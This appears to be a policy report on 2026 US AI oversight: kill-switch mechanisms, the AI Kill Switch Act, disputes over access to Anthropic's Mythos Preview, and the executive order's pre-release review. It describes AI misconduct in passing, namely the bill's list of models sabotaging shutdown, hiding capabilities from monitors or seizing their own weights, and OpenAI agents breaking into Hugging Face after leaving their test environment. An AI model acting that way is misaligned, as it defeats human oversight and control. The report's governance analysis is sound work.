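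The regulator would not have to track down a dangerous model, because every chip without a renewal would stop by itself. But a certificate valid for another month would not stop an attack today unless the regulator could cancel it remotely. A lock that checks only for a valid certificate would, without one, stop everything on the chip, including harmless work. The plan also warned, according to Slashdot, that criminals might attack the switch itself. Someone who took control of it could turn off a large part of a country's computing.

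All of this is harder when anyone can download a model's weights, as some developers, including several in China, allow. The developer has no connection to a downloaded copy and cannot recall it, so a system like OpenAI's cannot shut it off. Cloud companies can shut down copies on their own servers, and police can seize a computer if they find it. A chip licence would stop a copy on a licensed chip anywhere, but not one on a chip made without the lock. The same would be true if someone stole the weights of a closed model such as Mythos Preview.

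### The AI Kill Switch Act

These are all technical means, and a government needs legal authority to use them against a company's wishes. Trump's June 2 executive order gave the government no power to shut down a model, so the Commerce Department had to rely on export law when it took two newer Anthropic models offline on June 12.

On July 23, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, and would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a dedicated power to order them to use it. The secretary would act through the head of CISA and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

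An order requires a "covered incident" that has already occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
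- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights

Unintended harm meets the definition only if it is enormous, but a model hiding something from a monitoring program meets it even if no harm follows. The main limit on the secretary is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

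The sponsors said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addressed the problems behind two recent events, the Hugging Face break-in and the June action against Anthropic's models. The bill's text fits neither event well. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. The government could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. The sponsors objected that the Anthropic models were too good at hacking, but hacking ability alone is not a covered incident. For the same reason, the bill would not have allowed an order against Mythos Preview in April based only on its capabilities.

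A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and failing to respond would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no expiration date for orders.

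A company that disobeys an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The smallest of these companies would earn about $1.4 million a day from the model, so the maximum fine would be more than fourteen times that revenue.

The bill covers only companies that offer a model to others as an online service, so it would not apply to a developer that only publishes the model's weights. A cloud company that ran the same model for customers could be covered if it earned enough. The secretary could revise these definitions every year, taking into account how companies release their weights, but changing them would not recover copies that people had already downloaded.

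### Objections to a government switch

The most obvious worry is that a president could use such a power against companies he dislikes. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* said "the catch" was that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a president with control over releases could hold back one company's model while letting through a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. The worry is reasonable, given Judge Lin's finding that the administration had punished Anthropic for its criticism.

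The think tank accepted that the executive branch might need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Anthropic's models might have been legitimate. It wanted any such power to be temporary, with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for court review and reports to Congress, but has no expiry date or congressional override. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) found that lawmakers' proposals left it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified.

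Shutting off a model also hurts the people who depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised this concern for businesses. If a hospital or an airline relies on a model for its daily work, a shutdown order could itself cause harm. The bill would require the secretary to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and would allow the secretary to have companies prepare to move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. A backup helps only if the customer has tested it beforehand, and an earlier version may have the same fault.

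Trump also raised China when he said "There should be." An American shutdown order would not stop a Chinese company, and customers who feared losing an American model might switch to a Chinese one that they could download and keep. Officials were already debating whether to restrict such models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted in August. Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects the opposite effect on customers. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said, and he expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. That is plausible for a switch the company controls but less convincing for one the government controls, because a customer cannot know when an official will use it.

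### Trump's later remarks

By September Trump was resisting calls for new controls. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, had left Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. On September 12 Dario Amodei proposed a way to pace AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things he said would not happen, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*.

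On September 14 he wrote on his social network that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The New Daily's *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is ‘high IQ president’* (2026) quotes the rest of the post, in which he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and said his administration had already stopped people like Amodei from doing bad things. This can be reconciled with his April answer, because he still wanted someone, in this case the president, to be able to stop an AI company. The June action against Anthropic gave his boast some basis, but if he believes he already has the power, he has little reason to sign a law that limits when he may use it.

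At the United Nations on September 22, Trump announced that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence", and he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later he met leading AI executives and called for "tremendous self-regulation" (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI*). Self-regulation would leave the companies in control of any kill switch. Trump ended the session when a reporter began to ask about his earlier claim that rogue AI was a "hoax" (Wilkins, 2026, *Trump Handlers Cut Event*).

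In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would have required developers to include a way for people to shut down their systems. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked the request. He said that Congress risked killing innovation if it acted before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's Turkish-language report.

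Giella found little movement towards federal standards by November 19. Lieu and Moran's bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and some have promised to make AI safety a priority. Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if they won, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

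## Which agencies and companies could use Mythos Preview

On April 14, 2026, the White House budget office told Cabinet departments they might eventually be able to use Mythos Preview. No rule governed who could use the model. Anthropic chose the users, and federal officials tried to influence its choices through meetings and private objections.

### The budget office's email

Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic briefed senior officials on how attackers and defenders could use it. Staff from CISA and CAISI took part, according to an unnamed company official quoted in *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, a Bloomberg report published by the Miami Herald. After the announcement, agencies asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) whether they could use the model. They had reason to ask, because Trump had ordered them in February to drop Anthropic's products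 and a judge had suspended that order only in late March.

Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at OMB, answered with an email headed "Mythos Model Access" to the Departments of Defense, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State, among others. He wrote that OMB was working with AI companies and the intelligence agencies on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He told the departments to expect more information in the coming weeks but did not promise access or give a date.

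Bloomberg reported the email on April 16 as a step towards giving agencies the model. The next day an OMB spokesperson played it down. Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that there were no policy changes and no policy process under way at OMB. This is barely compatible with the email, in which Barbaccia had written only of "potentially" releasing something.

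### The April 17 meeting

That same Friday, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Bessent met Dario Amodei in the West Wing, Axios reported in *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). A Trump adviser told Axios that the quarrel with Anthropic had gone up to Wiles because everyone was complaining about it, and that she would hear Amodei out and "start to plot a way forward". Both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the government's other dealings with the company.

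The White House called it a "productive and constructive" introductory meeting, and said the two sides had discussed working together and "shared approaches and protocols" for the technology. Anthropic also called it productive, and listed cybersecurity, the AI race and AI safety as shared priorities. Neither side announced any access or said which agencies already had the model, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*, another Bloomberg report. A White House official had said earlier that the government would need a technical evaluation period before using any new technology. When reporters in Arizona asked Trump that day about Anthropic's visit to the White House, he said he had "no idea", according to AP's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

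The following Tuesday, Trump told CNBC that Anthropic's people had come in for "very good talks" and were "shaping up", and that a deal with the Pentagon was possible, the Washington Examiner reported. By April 29 the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply chain designation and adopt Anthropic's new models, including Mythos, according to Axios in *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). Officials invited companies to discuss possible wording, some of which could have reversed an OMB directive against using Anthropic. One source called the effort a way to "save face and bring em back in". The White House said that any announcement would come from the president and that everything else was speculation.

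Some officials thought Anthropic was exploiting the alarm. One accused it of "fear tactics" and complained to Axios that the company was using a "cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government" (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). The same official agreed that the government had to evaluate every leading model. David Sacks, one of Anthropic's best-known critics, thought the danger was mostly real this time. Like Anthropic, he attributed the model's hacking skill to general gains in coding.

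### The agencies that had the model

At least one intelligence agency was apparently using Mythos Preview before Barbaccia's promised information arrived. On April 19, Axios reported in *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that the NSA had the model, citing two unnamed sources. One said others in the Defense Department were using it too. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story. Later reports also listed the NSA as a user, but none quoted the agency or Anthropic confirming it.

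If the sources were right, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was adopting Anthropic's newest model while the department argued in court that the company was a security risk. Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, which explains why the military still had older versions but not why the NSA would start using a new one. Axios reported that the rest of the Pentagon was using Claude under old terms of service and was not receiving the latest updates.

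Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic, tried to separate Mythos from that case. Tangermann reports in *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic* that Michael called the model a "separate national security moment" on CNBC. MeriTalk reported that he also told a Politico conference the department would not use Anthropic as a vendor. That might have been literally true, since the NSA may have had the model without buying it in the ordinary way. A source told Axios that the agency was among the unnamed members of Anthropic's early-access group.

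Michael's position also has a stronger defence. He said he feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. If the company withdrew a model that the NSA was using to look for flaws in its own software, the agency would lose time, but no operation would fail. However, Axios' sources did not know how the NSA was using the model, which could also help the agency break into foreign networks. If the NSA was using it for that, it would be running the risk Michael described.

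Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, gave a simpler explanation in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). When the government regulates a company through a contract, the agency that negotiates it effectively sets policy for the whole administration. Other agencies then look for exceptions because they don't want to be bound by another agency's failed negotiation. One administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models. The Energy Department, for instance, had to worry about Chinese attacks on the power grid, and Anthropic's two restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons hardly affected that work.

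CISA's position was odder, since its job is to defend civilian networks. Axios's *Anthropic's peace talks* (2026), published on April 17, listed CISA among the agencies testing Mythos. Four days later, in Axios's *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), two sources said the agency had no access. The second article was almost certainly right, because a White House official said in June that CISA did not yet use the model. Anthropic had briefed the agency, which may explain the first article's mistake.

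Nobody publicly explained the omission. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Axios could not establish whether this had slowed the agency. Meanwhile, CAISI was reportedly testing the model, and the Treasury was negotiating for access so it could look for flaws in its own software. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was also negotiating for access on behalf of civilian agencies generally.

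CISA finally got access to Mythos Preview around the second week of June. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) cites two unnamed people, one of them a US official. They described full access, so this was apparently not the "modified version" that Barbaccia had mentioned. But the official said that Cairncross's office had set no clear parameters for using the model. Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reports that other agencies' technology chiefs had the same complaint, and that some were asking companies what Mythos could do because they had heard so little from the White House.

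Officials had discussed having CISA use Mythos to scan networks across the whole civilian government, starting with flaws that outsiders could reach. Nick Andersen, the agency's acting director, warned that no tool was "a magic wand" for fixing flaws or replacing old systems. The first reported use was narrower. In July, three months after Anthropic announced the model, *CISA uses Anthropic AI to scan federal code for flaws* (Lagonsin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that one CISA team was piloting Mythos to examine the source code of government software.

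### The objection to 70 more organisations

The White House tried to stop Anthropic from giving the model to more companies while federal agencies were still waiting for access. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the objection on April 29, and an unnamed administration official confirmed it to Bloomberg that night. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that officials had told the company they disagreed with its plan to add roughly 70 companies and organisations.

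Reports gave different figures for the plan, mostly because outlets counted different things. Anthropic had started with a little over 50 organisations, although Axios wrote of about 40. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), an AFP story, described an expansion "to 120 companies", which includes both the original 50 or so and the 70 to be added. Not all of the 120 would have been companies, because the first 50 reportedly included government agencies.

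The objection was awkward because the administration had been recommending the model. Bloomberg's first account of the April 7 meeting said only that Bessent and Powell had told the banks to take precautions. Its reports of April 16 and 17 said they had also urged the banks to use Mythos to look for weaknesses. By then, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were testing it. Three weeks after the meeting, officials were telling Anthropic not to give other companies the same access.

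The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to the danger of misuse and the worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's own work. No official explained either reason in detail on the record. A White House official told the *Journal* only that the administration was balancing innovation and security.

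A recent incident had added to the security worry. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's source supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

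The incident partly supports the White House. Every organisation that gets the model brings its own staff, contractors and suppliers, any of whom might let an outsider in, so expanding from 50 organisations to 120 would increase the risk. However, these users got in on the first day, when the group was at its smallest, and the company named one of its own suppliers as the possible route. Keeping the other 70 organisations out would not have closed that route. Stricter checks on everyone who handled the model would have addressed the problem more directly, and they could have been combined with an expansion.

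Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. The company had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarises the *Journal*'s report. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was holding "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more organisations.

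Neither side published figures that would settle this. The number of organisations doesn't show how much computing power they would need, because one large software company scanning all its code could use more than dozens of small utilities. Anthropic could also have reserved some capacity for the government and made the new organisations wait when demand was high. The best evidence against the officials' worry came five weeks later, when Anthropic added about twice as many organisations as it had first proposed. Anthropic may have gained capacity in the meantime, so this doesn't prove that the worry was baseless in April, but it does suggest that any shortage was brief.

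The worry also showed that the government already depended on the model or expected to. Less than two weeks earlier, OMB had said it was not giving agencies access to anything. The officials were presumably protecting the NSA's use of the model and future use by agencies still waiting for access.

### The case for wider access

Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and thought those companies might release them without adequate safeguards. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, predicted in April that the first such model would arrive within a few months, and that Chinese models anyone could download would match it a year to a year and a half after that. If he was right, withholding Mythos Preview from a water company would protect the company only until attackers had a similar model. The company would do better to use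 that time to find and fix the flaws in its systems.

The first group also underrepresented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The group's roughly 50 members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, so it was reasonable to expect that others would find many in software that nobody had yet searched.

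But Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them, so how much an expansion helps depends on who joins. Companies can repair the flaws they find in their own code, and many Glasswing members were using the model to write patches and to check new software before releasing it. When a company scans free software written by volunteers, it mostly adds to the volunteers' work. Many of the organisations that Anthropic eventually admitted maintain software that others rely on, and are best placed to turn findings into patches.

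### How the dispute ended

On June 2, the day Trump signed his executive order, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. That brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic did not name them, so outsiders could not tell how many had been among the original 70.

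Anthropic credited "several weeks of close collaboration" with the government, its existing partners and others, and did not mention the White House's objection. Officials may have won stricter conditions or changes to the list, or they may have dropped the matter. Nobody reported a formal order against the expansion, but Anthropic did not announce the expansion until about five weeks after the objection became public. Officials may have been able to use export law, as they did ten days later to take two newer Anthropic models offline. The company also had reasons to avoid a fight, since it was trying to win back federal customers and have its supply chain designation removed.

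The delay may have left flaws in place that the newcomers would have fixed in May, although nobody can say which. It also meant that CISA was still waiting for access on June 1. By then Anthropic had decided to admit CISA's counterpart, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

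Trump's June 2 order created a voluntary process for choosing "trusted partners", the organisations that get a powerful model before its general release. Three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay".

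The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. The aim was to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. The gap was different for Mythos Preview, which the public could not use at all and which a few dozen private organisations had before most of the government did. The memorandum gives agencies no power to make a company sell them a model, so Anthropic could still decide whom to supply.

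Trump also addressed the Pentagon's main complaint about Anthropic in the policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system on which American forces depend. Anthropic might already meet this requirement when the military runs Claude on military computers, which the company cannot access. The requirement would be harder to meet if an agency used a model on Anthropic's computers, because the company could cut off the service at any time.

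As far as the law allows, agency heads must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) pointed this provision out to its clients and expected the policy's general principles to become requirements in government contracts. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, for example to test a model or share intelligence about threats, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. An agency could deem Anthropic an unacceptable supplier and still use Mythos for security work under an exception. This would formalize roughly the arrangement that the NSA reportedly had in April.

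The memorandum does not mention Anthropic or lift the supply chain designation, so it did not give agencies the way around it that the White House had been drafting in April. It also did not settle the argument behind the designation. It forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but Amodei had objected that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate and so might allow. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Trump left the rules on autonomous weapons, the other subject of the dispute, to Defense Secretary Hegseth, giving him 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive. Hegseth had told Congress on April 30 that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic.

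## How the executive order's pre-release review works

In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, Trump invited AI developers to show the government their most capable models before giving them to outside organisations. Developers can decline. Several of the largest already let the Commerce Department test their models before release, so the order mainly changed which agencies do the testing and gave the government a role in choosing a model's first users.

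### The agreements that came first

The testing dates from August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the Biden-era body that became CAISI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. It would also suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

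On May 5, 2026, four weeks after the Mythos announcement, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to write an exploit. The agreements also allowed testing on classified systems and let experts from other agencies take part. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

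These arrangements were fragile. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Congress had never written CAISI's responsibilities into law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and that some frontier developers had not signed an agreement.

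Intelligence agencies had also depended heavily on the companies' help. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official described the earlier tests as "a lot of hand holding", in which developers explained what they expected a model to do. The official said the government now felt ready to test a model without the developers' help.

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the order as largely extending existing practice to more agencies. That is a fair description for the companies, but for CAISI the order was closer to a demotion, because the classified tests of hacking ability went to other agencies.

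In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, asked the Commerce Department to explain press reports that the White House had ousted two of CAISI's leaders and that CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements. By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

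### The steps in section 3

Most of the order covers matters other than pre-release review. In section 2, Trump gave the Defense Department, CISA and the committee responsible for national security systems until July 2 to prioritise the defence of government networks. He also created the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, told the budget office to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools to detect flaws, and gave the federal personnel office until August 1 to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists. In section 4, he told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The section creates no new crimes, so prosecutors are to use existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud.

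Section 3 covers new models. The Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary (through the Director of the NSA) and the Homeland Security Secretary (through the Director of CISA) had until August 1 to set up the review. The Federal Register text divides the decisions as follows.

| Step | Who decides | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the classified tests and the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (through the head of NIST) |
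| Determine what counts as a "covered frontier model" | The Director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the Director of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Defense Department |
| Ask whether a particular model is covered | The developer | Nobody |
| Give the government access before partners get the model | The developer | Nobody |
| Choose the trusted partners | The developer and the government together | Not specified |

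The agencies must first write classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a covered frontier model. The order doesn't describe the tests or give a figure for the threshold. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer isn't guaranteed to learn how its model scored.

The NSA Director makes the final decision, but the order's wording leaves some doubt about what the Director decides. The agencies must "determine the threshold", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the Director. Read literally, this lets the Director set the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads it as the power to decide whether a given model has crossed the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based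 Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes that the Director does both, which is probably how it has to work, because the order gives no one else the job of applying the threshold.

The Director need not consult the Commerce Department, whose staff had been testing models for nearly two years, about this determination. The department has a say only when the other agencies design the process. CSIS objects that giving White House chief of staff Susie Wiles a role puts political judgement ahead of technical expertise. But the lead agencies only have to consult Wiles, through the National Cyber Director, and do not need her consent.

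Once the process exists, a developer starts a review by asking whether a model "under development" is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, officials' use of the model, and the risk of insider leaks. Companies have good reason to insist on these conditions because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. A copy of the model on government computers would be much more valuable to a thief than a connection to the model on the developer's computers, but the order doesn't specify which kind of "access" it means.

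The developer and the government then "collaborate" to select the trusted partners, aiming to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure. The order has no rule for settling disagreements over a partner. Since the process is voluntary, the developer presumably has the final say, as Anthropic did when the White House objected to its 70 additional organisations.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" that developers would have to meet before building a new model or making it available to others. But the clause restricts only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could still use export law against two Anthropic models ten days later. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable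 in court, so a developer that felt forced into a "voluntary" review would have to sue under some other law.

### What changed between May and June

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on May 21. The text leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full, so the two versions can be compared directly.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes from the draft, both in section 3. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joined the list of officials to consult. His addition gave him a formal place in the discussion but did not bring in a new agency, since the draft already included the Director of NIST, who works for him. The remaining edits are minor wording changes,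 such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government".

The clause against licensing is word for word the same in the leaked draft and the signed June order. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) wrongly lists it as a June addition, which makes the signed order look like a retreat from a compulsory scheme. The scheme was voluntary in both versions, and the June version takes less of companies' time.

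### When the 30 days run

The order's 30 days, like the 90 days in the earlier draft, are counted before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. Public release comes later, and the order sets no period between the two releases. Many accounts of the order describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) did so on the day of the signing, and CyberScoop had described the draft's 90 days in the same way.

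Anthropic planned no public release of Mythos Preview, so a review tied to public release would never have started. The order's wording, however, would have allowed officials to begin testing on March 8, 30 days before the announcement, if the order had existed then and Anthropic had agreed.

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to its partners on October 1 and to the public on November 15. Under the May draft, government access could have begun on July 3. Under the signed order, it could begin on September 1. BGR reported that some in the industry had wanted 14 days, which would have moved the date to September 17. If the 30 days were mistakenly counted back from the public release, they would begin on October 16, two weeks after the partners received the model.

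These are the earliest possible dates. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply with the order.

The 30 days apply to covered models, but officials can hardly tell whether a model is covered without some access to test it. The order doesn't specify whether this initial test counts toward the 30 days. If it doesn't, and the test takes two weeks, the developer in the example has to approach the government by August 18 or delay the partner release.

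Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that an unnamed source asked whether, under the 90-day draft, a company that had given a model to the American government would have to wait before sharing it with allied governments that wanted to run their own safety tests. Neither text defines a trusted partner, so it is unclear whether Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, would count as one. The cut to 30 days would shorten any such wait but leaves it unclear whether companies would have to wait at all.

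### How many models at once

Longer reviews are also more likely to overlap. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite this figure in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) when they ask whether CAISI had the resources for a 90-day review.

At that pace, a new model arrives about every 15 days. If every model is covered and its developer uses the full review period, an average of about six models would be under review at once with a 90-day period, about two with a 30-day period, and about one with a 14-day period. Releases tend to bunch together, so the number would sometimes be higher.

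A shorter review period doesn't reduce the work, although it looks easier to staff because fewer models are under review at once. Suppose the government has six testers and a new model arrives every 15 days. With 90-day reviews, six models share the testers, so each gets one tester for 90 days. With 30-day reviews, two models share them, so each gets three testers for 30 days. Either way, each model receives 90 days of one person's work, because that amount depends on the number of testers and how often models arrive, not on the length of the review.

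The shorter period reduces the delay for the developer, but it also gives testers less time. Adding testers can't always make up for this, for instance when an early result suggests a new experiment. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time that AI companies allow them. His remark appears in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of staff comments compiled by Rosen and O'Brien.

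CAISI conducted more than 40 evaluations in the 20 months after the first agreements, or about two a month, the same pace as in Chilson's example. This gives only a rough idea of what the government could handle, because some of those evaluations may have been brief and the order puts the hacking tests under agencies whose capacity for this work is not public.

### What the order leaves open

Developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that outsiders will not be able to comment on the criteria, though they usually can comment on a federal standard. Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, says the criteria are secret because adversaries could use published tests to work out which exploits the government can detect.

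That is a good reason to hide the tests, but a weaker reason to hide which kinds of ability trigger a review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares the order with export controls, under which the government published limits such as the length of an encryption key but kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy suggests a similar public filter for AI models. One candidate is the amount of computation used in training, for which earlier federal policy set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This is a crude guide to danger, because a little extra training afterwards can make a model much more capable, but developers know the amount before training starts, so they would at least know to expect a review.

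The threshold is hard to set, even in secret. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen explains that a model that looks unremarkable in an isolated test may become a powerful hacking tool when someone connects it to other software and lets it work unsupervised. A narrow threshold would miss such models, while a broad one would use up the time of the few people qualified to test them.

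Nobody outside the government checks the result. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and applies it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, several of which already do classified work for the Defense Department, assess the tests before agencies make the final decision. This would add time and cost but would not require the government to publish anything secret. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress, so legislators may be unable to tell whether the NSA treats companies consistently.

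There are no published criteria for choosing trusted partners either. A company that gets a model early can repair its software before its competitors can. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that officials could use their influence over the list of partners to favour some companies over others. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which would let a water company, for instance, see whether it qualified.

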